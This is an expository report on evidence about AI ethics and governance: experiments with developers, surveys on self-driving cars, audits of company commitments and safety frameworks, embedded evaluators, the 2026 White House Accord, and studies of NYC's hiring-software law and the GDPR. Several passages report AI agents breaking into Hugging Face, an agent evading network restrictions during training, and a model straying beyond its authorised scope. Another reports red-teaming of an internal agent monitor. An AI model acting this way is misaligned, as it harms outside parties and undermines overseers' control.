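The students in the replication barely cheated, so the moral reminder had little cheating to prevent. Without the reminder, those who could cheat claimed only 0.15 more grids than those who could not, compared with 1.16 in the original. Participants also had little to gain from cheating, because only two of them, drawn at random, would receive the $10 per grid. In the original experiment, an extra false claim was therefore worth about nine cents on average. The replication is good evidence against a large and reliable effect of recalling the Commandments on this task. It is weaker evidence about people with more to gain, such as an engineer whose bonus depends on shipping a product by Friday.

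Honesty oaths have worked better. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2024) describes a trial in which 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played an online game for real money and could gain by under-reporting their income for tax. The researchers compared 21 oaths, proposed and selected by 44 experts, with no oath. Ten of the oaths significantly raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

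Swearing an oath commits a person to a particular future action, which recalling a list of commandments does not. That may be why the oaths worked, but the trial was also large enough, with nearly a thousand people per group on average, to detect effects that the ACM experiment would almost certainly have missed. Eleven of the 21 oaths had no significant benefit, and neither experts nor laypeople correctly predicted which would work best, so an untested oath for AI developers could easily be ineffective. The participants were ordinary internet users who had to keep their word for the length of a game, whereas developers would have to keep theirs for years, against pressure from an employer.

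### Experiments with people who build AI

Controlled experiments on AI developers are rare. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who build AI commercially. Of these, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. The interviews suggest that attitudes have changed. Studies from 2019 to 2022 often found developers who had never considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work, while later studies found that most developers could explain why these mattered. Training has not kept pace, and developers who recognise a value in principle often give it low priority in daily work.

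Developers in Europe often said that the European Union's data protection law had made them aware of these issues, especially privacy. If they are right, binding law can strengthen ethical norms as well as punish breaches, although interviews cannot show what they would have thought without the law.

One experiment measured what engineers built rather than what they said they would do. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, had about 400 AI engineers write algorithms to predict people's performance in mathematics. The researchers randomly varied the engineers' incentives, the quality of their training data, their awareness of bias and their technical knowledge of AI ethics. They examined 8.2 million predictions for 20,000 people whose true performance was known.

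Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About one-third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder and responding more to incentives when they had it. Managers often decide which data to buy or collect, which may limit how much the conscience of individual engineers can improve AI. An engineer who wants to build a fair system may achieve little with a bad dataset, and may also try less hard.

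*The Origin and Opportunities of Developers' Perceived Code Accountability* (Bartsch, Lother and colleagues, 2024) linked feeling accountable for code to better code but less willingness to contribute. It drew on interviews with 26 developers of open-source AI software, which anyone may use and modify. The usual licences exclude legal liability, and most contributors are volunteers with no employer to discipline them, but some still felt accountable for their code. In economic theory, strict liability has a similar effect, because people take more care and do less of the risky activity. If fewer people contribute to free software that companies around the world depend on, bugs could stay unrepaired for longer. The 26 interviews can only suggest this trade-off between code quality and participation, and confirming it would take an experiment that varies accountability.

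### Codes backed by a profession

The experiment tested only the effect of reading the ACM code, because participants faced no penalty for ignoring it. Its null result therefore does not refute professional ethics backed by licensing or sanctions. Doctors, for example, can lose the right to practise if they break their profession's rules. That threat might change the behaviour of people who are not swayed by reading a code, provided they think someone will notice a violation.

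Most AI developers face no such threat. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) contrasts them with doctors, who share a professional history and long-standing standards of good conduct. Software engineering has historically had no licensing scheme and no settled standard of care for judging practitioners. AI developers also come from many disciplines with different habits and obligations. *Excuses, excuses* (2025) adds that developers feel responsible for more than their assigned role, but have no strong community to scrutinise their choices and often work in places that make it hard to act on their conscience.

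Some of the engineers in the Volkswagen case objected to their managers about the software but did not go to the authorities, so a clearer statement of right and wrong would probably have made little difference. A professional body with the power to investigate might have given them somewhere to complain, and the risk of losing a licence would have given them a selfish reason to do so.

*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development and why we have to solve it* (2021) proposes medicine's professional codes as the template for AI because the two fields have a similar impact on society, but it does not test this proposal experimentally. A large impact is a reason to want an effective code, but it does not show that medicine's would work for programmers. Doctors can also lose their licence, whereas programmers do not need one to be hired. An experiment could give developers a code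 and tell a randomly chosen group that an outside body will review a sample of their decisions and can suspend them from the project. Comparing this group with developers who had only read the code would show how much the threat of review and suspension changes their decisions.

### The social dilemma of self-driving cars

People may approve of a safety rule and still refuse to buy a product that follows it. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) studied this through six online surveys in the United States, with a total of 1,928 participants. The surveys used hypothetical crashes in which a self-driving car must kill either its own passenger or a larger number of pedestrians. The paper calls a car utilitarian if it is programmed to minimise the total number of deaths.

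| Participants | Question | Result |
|---:|---|---|
| 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger or to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% chose sacrificing the passenger |
| 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians? | 23% approved when it saved one; approval rose with the number saved |
| 259 | How likely are you to buy the car if you and a family member would be in it? | Median of 19 out of 100 for a utilitarian car, 50 for one that protects its passengers |
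| 267 | How would you divide 100 points among different algorithms? | Sacrificing the passenger to save ten received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for one's own |
| 376 | Should the law enforce the sacrifice? | Average agreement was below the midpoint in every scenario, though higher for algorithms than for human drivers |
| 393 | How likely are you to buy a self-driving car with and without such a law? | Median of 21 out of 100 with the law, 59 without it |

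Participants thus wanted other people to drive utilitarian cars but wanted to ride in cars that put the passenger first themselves. This is a social dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each person gains by opting out. Governments often solve such dilemmas by requiring everyone to cooperate. Some, for example, require children to be vaccinated before they start school. But participants opposed a requirement that cars be utilitarian, and it made them less interested in buying one.

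Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that regulation might be necessary but counterproductive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a region has 1,000 road deaths a year and self-driving cars would prevent 90% of them if everyone switched. Each percentage point of adoption then saves nine lives a year. If a law requiring utilitarian programming would save five more lives a year at full adoption, it would do more harm than good if it put off one driver in a hundred. The conclusion depends on the crashes where such programming matters being rare, which the researchers accept, and on the cars being much safer than human drivers.

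It also depends on people doing what they said in the survey. The participants earned 25 cents each, did not necessarily represent the American population, and were imagining a product they could not yet buy. In the sixth survey, the same people rated the car with and without the law, which may have encouraged them to exaggerate the contrast. The researchers cautioned that the gap reflected opinion at the beginning of a new public issue and might not last. A passenger who hails a driverless taxi today probably chooses the ride on price and waiting time, and may never ask what the software would do in a crash where someone would die whatever it did.

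People also respond differently when they have to steer. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), participants drove a simulated car in virtual reality and faced similar dilemmas. They generally chose to save more lives, even when this meant sacrificing themselves. This is consistent with the surveys, since a virtual death harms no one, whereas the buying question asked people to commit themselves and their families in advance. The buying question is more relevant for predicting sales, but a better test would use real cars and real prices.

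Vignettes are most useful for showing what a judgement depends on. By holding the rest of the story constant, the researchers showed that approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved and fell when a family member was in the car. The participants had nothing at stake, so the researchers could not tell how many people would act on these judgements.

### The Moral Machine

Some of the same researchers used the method on a much larger scale in the Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016. Visitors saw two possible outcomes of an unavoidable crash and chose which one the car should cause. The site collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors generally preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was considerably weaker in a group of countries that included much of East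 Asia, so a manufacturer that wanted its cars to follow public opinion would have to program them differently in different places.

There are strong objections to using these results for policy. The visitors were volunteers, disproportionately young men with internet access, so even 40 million answers do not represent the world's population. The scenarios specified facts a car could not know, such as a pedestrian's occupation, and treated each death as certain, when a real car would have to estimate probabilities. A popular preference may also be unlawful or unjust. A German government ethics commission concluded in 2017 that cars must not choose between victims by age or sex. The Moral Machine is better evidence of which choices would provoke outrage, and where, than of how a car should behave.

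### Whether regulation makes people more willing to use AI

The fall in buying interest from 59 to 21 was a response to a law on passenger sacrifice, which would have made the car more dangerous for its buyer, so it does not show that regulation in general puts customers off. A law requiring brake tests or crash reports protects the buyer along with everyone else, and could plausibly increase sales by reassuring people who cannot judge the software for themselves.

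People's priorities suggest which rules they would welcome. A 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues, summarised by Deng and colleagues, compared the priorities of AI practitioners with those of a representative sample of the American public. The public gave more weight than practitioners to transparency, accountability and privacy, and was more inclined to put safety and privacy ahead of other values. Practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance. Developers who rely on their own priorities may therefore neglect protections that their users care about more.

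People give up nothing when they rank values, but a real rule may raise a product's price or delay its release. A conjoint experiment deals with this by asking people to choose between packages whose features vary at random. One package might include independent safety testing and cost $25 a month, while another might have no testing and cost $20. Researchers can use many such choices to estimate how much extra people would pay for the testing, and whether they would rather have a different protection for the same money.

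## Audits of promises: whether companies keep their principles

AI companies publish ethical principles and make promises to governments. Researchers can check whether the companies keep them, provided the commitments are specific enough and the evidence is public. These checks have no control group, so researchers cannot tell from them how a company would have behaved without its promise.

### Agreement on principles

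In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Jobin, Ienca and Vayena reviewed 84 sets of guidelines from companies, governments and other organisations, most of them published after 2016. The most common principle was transparency, which appeared in 73 of them, followed by fairness (68), avoiding harm and taking responsibility (60 each), and privacy (47).

The agreement was shallower than it appears from these counts, because the guidelines differed on what each principle meant, whom it bound and how to carry it out. A company that promises fairness in a hiring model could aim to select men and women at the same rate or to have the same error rate for both, but it often cannot do both. A promise of transparency might mean publishing the training data or only telling customers that they are talking to a machine. Principles also conflict, for example when explaining a security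 measure would help someone defeat it, and the guidelines gave little help in deciding which should prevail. Companies could therefore endorse the same principles and behave quite differently without breaking a promise.

### The 2023 promises to the White House

The White House obtained more specific promises in 2023. Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments in July. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish their models' limitations. They said they would keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues took effect.

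In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording of each from the original text. The commitment on model weights, for example, has separate indicators for cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. A company earned a point for each indicator if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 that it met it. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

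The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points, one more than Anthropic. Apple got only four, but it had signed just five months before the cut-off. The weakest topic was the security of model weights, on which 11 companies scored nothing. The paper's abstract gives the average for this topic as 17%, which matches the individual company scores, but the results section gives 22.9%. The next weakest was rewards for outsiders who report flaws, at 34.4%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, and no company earned the one for helping citizens understand what AI can and cannot do.

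Some of the high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92.2% on watermarking and similar labels for AI-generated content, but half of them received full marks because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. If that commitment is excluded, the overall average falls to about 47%. Every company reported what its models can do, but doing so also advertises the models.

A company could miss a point without breaking its promise. The companies had promised to protect their weights, not to explain publicly how they did it, and an explanation might help someone steal them. A company could also earn a point for limited action. Meta got one for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers did not compare each company's conduct before and after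 it signed, so a high score may reflect what a company was already doing.

The promises also had gaps. The July version covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company that stayed slightly behind its rivals had arguably promised nothing about its new models. The September version instead set the threshold at each company's own best existing model. After the 2024 presidential election, the signatories had to decide whether promises made to one administration still applied under the next. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that only some of the 16 companies explicitly said they would keep theirs.

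### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy for testing its models for dangerous abilities and responding if a model reaches a capability threshold, the level at which extra safeguards begin. Twelve companies published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and these are now the industry's most detailed promises.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have reached 54%, so the technology's novelty explains only part of the shortfall. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about decisions as serious as pausing development.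 Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which also helped devise the ideal framework they used as a benchmark. They scored what the companies had written, so a company that does more than it promises would score too low, and one that ignores its policy would score too high.

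The newest comparable scoring, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers conduct as well as documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The panel's best grade for safety frameworks alone was a B-. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give the evidence, so the ranking is more informative than the exact grades.

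A framework is useful as a promise only if people notice when the company changes it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracked individual commitments from one version of a framework to the next. When companies changed the substance of an existing commitment, they weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document in 75% of cases. That figure excludes 173 entirely new commitments. Counting those as changes lowers the share to a little under half.

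Zhu then checked whether companies' own accounts of their revisions disclosed each change. For 30% of the changes, the company did not mention even the general topic. For another 34%, it mentioned the topic but left out the substance or direction of the change. Companies were less open about weakenings, 70% of which fell into one of these two groups, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, once defined a threshold partly as AI research going twice as fast as in 2020–2024. It later dropped the number, and its announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

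Zhu wrote the coding rules and made the final decisions alone. The other coders were all Claude models, made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study. They largely agreed with Zhu about which commitments had changed, but agreed less about whether the company had properly announced the changes. The finding that most changes to existing commitments weakened them is therefore more reliable than the estimated share of changes that weren't properly announced. Neither finding shows that anyone meant to hide anything, since the people who write these announcements may be more interested in the new measures.

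### How ethics staff win and lose arguments

Whether a company keeps its promises depends partly on the employees whose job is to hold it to them, and they often fail. More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies give responsible-AI work lower priority than building and launching products.

The product team usually sets the timetable and budget, so staff who test a model for bias or privacy problems may have time for only a superficial check. Managers assign engineers to build the model, which leaves few people with the skills to examine it. Senior managers frequently resist safeguards that would cost money or delay a launch. Some employees avoid this work because other projects offer more resources, and those who stay take on extra duties and risk burning out. These problems are worse at start-ups, because a company worried about survival has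 little time for a bias assessment.

Staff tend to persuade managers by giving them a reason other than ethics. They point out that a law requires the work, or soon will, and this argument is especially effective in companies with an established legal department. They also appeal to reputation and long-term profit. In two of the studies, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once customers visibly wanted it. Researchers who design tools for these teams instead try to reduce the extra work by fitting the checks into steps engineers already take.

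Staff who rely on commercial arguments have no answer when the ethical choice is unprofitable. Several studies describe companies that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, or followed ethical practices only when these suited the business. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and much of its evidence comes from interviews with staff, who may remember their defeats better than their managers' reasons. Still, the pattern is consistent across many companies and years. A specific public promise probably helps an employee in these arguments, because breaking it could embarrass the company, but the company can change the promise.

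### Promises under pressure

Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, after thousands of employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. In February 2025 it deleted the promise, along with one about surveillance that violates international norms. Dropping the weapons promise carried no legal penalty. Two Google executives argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments sharing their values should cooperate on national security. The Future of Life Institute found that by 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also reversed earlier bans on military use, although Anthropic kept limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

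Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. There is a serious argument for this condition, because if one company stops alone, a less careful rival may take the lead and the world may be no safer. But in a close race no company has a significant lead, so the condition would excuse every company from pausing when competition makes carelessness most likely. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause pledges.

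Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments, but Zhu counted 86 material changes in that revision and found 27 that the company's account did not mention even in general terms. One of the 27 removed a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might require stronger safeguards. The revision was Anthropic's largest, yet the company did not publish a marked-up copy showing every edit, as it had for five others.

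Companies nevertheless paused some of their work several times later that year. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On 20 September, an OpenAI agent evaded network restrictions during training. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

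OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

These decisions cost money, and they count against the view that companies never slow down voluntarily. Six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it held back anyway, so the text of a pledge is a poor guide to whether a company will show restraint. However, the summer pauses lasted only weeks and came after systems had caused trouble, whereas the old pledges were supposed to stop a company before that point. A company has commercial reasons to delay a product that ignores instructions, as a carmaker would delay a car with faulty brakes. The harder test would be whether a company held back a model that worked well for customers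 and sold well but was dangerous to everyone else.

### Embedded evaluators

Outsiders had to rely on the companies' own statements for most of this, because they cannot see whether a company has stopped a training run, how well it guards its weights, or what it does with models it never releases. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because there are no standardised external audits.

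Most outside testers have sent prompts to a model through an interface. An embedded evaluator gets access similar to an employee's, including internal systems, documents and staff, usually in the company's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early trials. In March 2026 one person from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved, and there were so many records that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

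On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the agreements' terms at length, and the table compares them with those Charnock and colleagues recommend.

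| Term | Recommended by Charnock and colleagues | OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuous | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | The same as employees doing similar work, unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse | Selected models, data and records; limited contact with staff and no access to Slack, the internal messaging system |
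| Subject | Monitoring of internal agents, security controls on those agents, and model alignment | Mainly alignment and safeguards; a broader review of monitoring by METR still to be agreed |
| Publication | A detailed report at least every three months | Two reports from Apollo; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Sensitive information only, never a finding because it is unfavourable | The same rule for Apollo, with an extra restriction on what employees say |

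Under the extra restriction, Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. So if an employee tells Apollo about a problem that left no written record, the public might learn only that something was missing.

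None of the four organisations has the task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but OpenAI limited the first phase to its largest reinforcement-learning run and acknowledged that this was narrower than the proposal. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which makes it more like a contractor than an auditor.

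Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge, and Mowshowitz agrees. The researchers have a grievance against the company, but the terms support their criticism, because auditors would have less freedom to ask questions and read messages than an employee doing similar work. The agreements still improve on testing through an interface. Apollo, for instance, will place six people inside the company and examine training records that outsiders do not normally see.

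### The White House Accord

OpenAI said the November agreements met its commitments under another promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence".) President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives their reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

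The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring contrasts the accord with an order Trump had issued in June, which set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. The accord leaves the examination to private auditors. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that it also names no common auditor and no standard method of testing, so each company can choose its auditor and influence what the auditor looks for.

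A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is responsible for following up the accord. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle the technology. Its chair, the Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, runs a working group on the accord with the National Cyber Director. Another of its leaders will build a system for companies to report breaches, jailbreaks and similar incidents. The task force warned companies that it would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action. But it discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, so it is unclear what it could do to a company that ignored the warning.

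On 3 December the task force met the signatories and set dates, according to Reuters. The companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for controlling their models by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The wording was weaker on the fourth layer, where each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review its compliance.

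Parts of the accord are easier to check than the 2023 commitments because they have dates. A journalist can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is, and a refusal would be revealing. It will be harder to find out whether the auditor saw anything important, because no announced date covers the auditor's access or the publication of its findings. An auditor that the company selects and pays also has a reason not to displease it.

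### Ethics washing and the reply to it

Critics accuse companies of "ethics washing" when they adopt ethical language to improve their image or discourage regulation without changing what they do. If the accusation were right, companies would keep the promises that cost little or attract customers, and drop the expensive ones. Much of the evidence fits this pattern. All 16 companies in the White House study described their models' abilities, but most published nothing about how they protected the weights. Google and Anthropic withdrew promises that had become commercially or politically inconvenient. The pauses of 2026 fit less well, because OpenAI and Anthropic delayed valuable work. Ethics washing therefore describes some promises better than others, and describes the companies as a whole poorly.

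Defenders of soft law reply that, because of the pacing problem, the alternative is often no rule at all. The White House commitments, for example, applied from 2023, but California and New York did not pass their laws on frontier AI models until 2025. Marchant adds in his Carnegie Council essay that officials can try a soft rule and abandon it if it fails.

Soft law can also provide the text of later statutes. Companies first wrote safety frameworks voluntarily, but the European Union and several American states now require them. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. The accord's signatories also accepted that turning their promises into law might eventually make sense. A court may therefore be able to enforce a framework that a company wrote mainly for its image.

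However, if breaking a specific commitment can lead to a fine, the company's lawyers will prefer a vague one, and the company can usually revise the document. Zhu compared revisions from before and after California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies failed to clearly identify 60% of their changes before the law and 67% after. The comparison covers only eight revisions, too few to blame the law for the increase, but there is no sign yet that the law has made companies more open. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Outsiders could then see that a promise had changed, but not whether the company had been keeping it.

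Marchant suggests that companies also comply with soft law because they hope to keep governments from imposing stricter formal rules. On this view, companies make voluntary promises partly because of the threat of legislation, and a promise can be sincere and still be a way of delaying a statute. Companies may then stop complying if the threat weakens. Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules, so the companies that signed his accord have less reason to fear federal legislation if they neglect it, although they still face European and state law.

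## Studies of laws in force: compliance, safety and cost

Most AI laws are too new for anyone to know what they have achieved. New York City's law on hiring software is an exception, because researchers and state auditors have checked how well it works. Economists have also tried to measure what the European Union's data protection law cost app developers. Robots and self-driving cars have longer safety records, but these are better evidence about the machines than about the laws.

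### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks job candidates. Since July 2023, employers that use such software have had to hire an independent auditor every year to test it for racial and sex bias. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate for the most successful group. If the software passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum for it.

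For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched employers' websites as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers. Fourteen of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city had posted an audit.

These numbers do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because the law applies only if the software's score is the sole factor, counts for more than any other factor or is used to overrule a human. Each employer judges for itself whether that is so, and two companies could use the same product while only one has to audit it. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company had complied by no longer using such tools for jobs in the city, so there was no audit to find. An outsider who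 finds no audit on an employer's website therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

The audits that employers published were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 ratios fell below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market score lower than that. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. A cautious lawyer might recommend this, because the maximum fine for a single violation lasting a year is $547,500, whereas a bad ratio on a public website could help rejected candidates bring a much larger discrimination claim.

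Compliance was hardly more visible a year later. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that a crowd-sourced tracker listed 25 companies with published audits.

The city did little to find out more. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible department waited for complaints, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. Its staff had found one problem in their review of 32 companies' published audits, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their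 software.

Local Law 144 is hard law with daily fines, but for two years employers who ignored it faced little risk of a penalty. This was partly because of how the law was drafted. The city could have covered every tool that scores candidates, required employers to file their audits in a public register, and placed duties on the vendors who build the software and hold its data. The results therefore suggest that this law worked poorly, but they are only weak evidence against mandatory audits in general. They also don't show whether discrimination has risen or fallen.

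### What the GDPR cost app developers

European authorities have enforced the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) much more actively. By April 2022 they had issued 1,054 fines totalling more than €1.6 billion, as Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) note in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. The law, which took effect in May 2018, requires developers to protect personal data and obtain consent before using it for purposes such as targeted advertising, so it can raise an app's costs and reduce its revenue.

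The economists tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store, checking every quarter from mid-2016 to late 2019 which were still available. The number available rose to 2.8 million at the end of 2017, then fell by almost a million, about a third, within a year. The rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47%. New apps often took months to show up in the data, which could have made the latest quarters look worse than they were, so the economists compared apps they had first observed at the same age.

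Janßen and colleagues argue that the apps that were never launched matter more than those that were withdrawn. A developer who withdraws an app already knows that it has few users. Success is much harder to predict before launch, so a law that halves the number of new apps may prevent hits as well as failures. Consistent with this, the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Using a model of the market, they estimated that the law would eventually reduce consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, by 32%.

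Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) disputed the claim that the GDPR caused a third of apps to leave Google's store. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and it was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day the following March, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. The number of apps in Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, did not fall comparably. The economists who made the claim also had no control group, because the GDPR applies to any developer in the world who handles the data of people in the EU.

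This criticism weakens the figure for departing apps more than the figure for new ones. The number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, and Google's clean-up can't explain that fall. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the GDPR's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The GDPR probably did discourage some new apps, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the fall in both stores began before May 2018, perhaps because developers were anticipating the law or the market was already slowing.

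The 32% estimate also measures only cost. Apps asked for fewer sensitive permissions after the law, although that partly continued an earlier trend. The model leaves out benefits such as leaks prevented and location data never sold to advertisers. A policymaker would need to estimate those benefits before deciding whether the law was worthwhile.

Laws on frontier models may not have the same drawbacks as the GDPR. The GDPR applies to a student with one app as well as to Google, while the heaviest duties in the American frontier laws apply to companies with revenue above $500 million a year. Such a law could still slow those companies down, but it is less likely to prevent a small competitor from starting.

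### Machinery law and compensation for defects

Industrial robots have come under machinery law for decades. Before selling a machine in the European Union, a manufacturer must assess its hazards, design them out where possible, guard against the rest and declare that the machine meets the legal requirements. The law states these requirements in general terms, and technical standards give detailed ways to meet them. The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was last revised in 2025. The American workplace safety agency has no standard specifically for robots and relies on general rules, such as those on guarding machines and cutting their power during repairs.

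*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found only 41 deaths in those 26 years. Most involved a stationary robot striking a worker, often during maintenance, when people have to go inside the safety fence. The low total is consistent with guards working well, but we can't tell from it how much the law achieved, because manufacturers also have to satisfy insurers and factory owners, and no comparable country used robots for decades without any safety rules.

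Manufacturers have been able to certify most machines themselves, but the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A conventional safety device, such as a light curtain that stops a robot arm when someone reaches in, behaves the same way every time, but one that uses machine learning to recognise people might fail on an unusual posture or unfamiliar clothing. Manufacturers must also protect safety software against tampering, and some systems must keep data on their safety decisions for a year, which investigators could use after an accident.

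The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also changes what happens after an accident. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. It imposes strict liability and makes defects in opaque systems easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer may try to rebut the presumption.

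Suppose a household robot drops a pan of boiling water on its owner after a software update. Under the directive she can claim against the manufacturer even though the robot was safe when she bought it, provided the manufacturer controlled the update. If the manufacturer refuses to hand over the update's test results, the presumption works in her favour. Her claim is weaker if the harm is purely financial, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not ordinary business losses. The directive also excludes free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and it does not help her if the manufacturer cannot pay. Because it covers only newly marketed products, it will take years of court cases to show how well the presumptions work.

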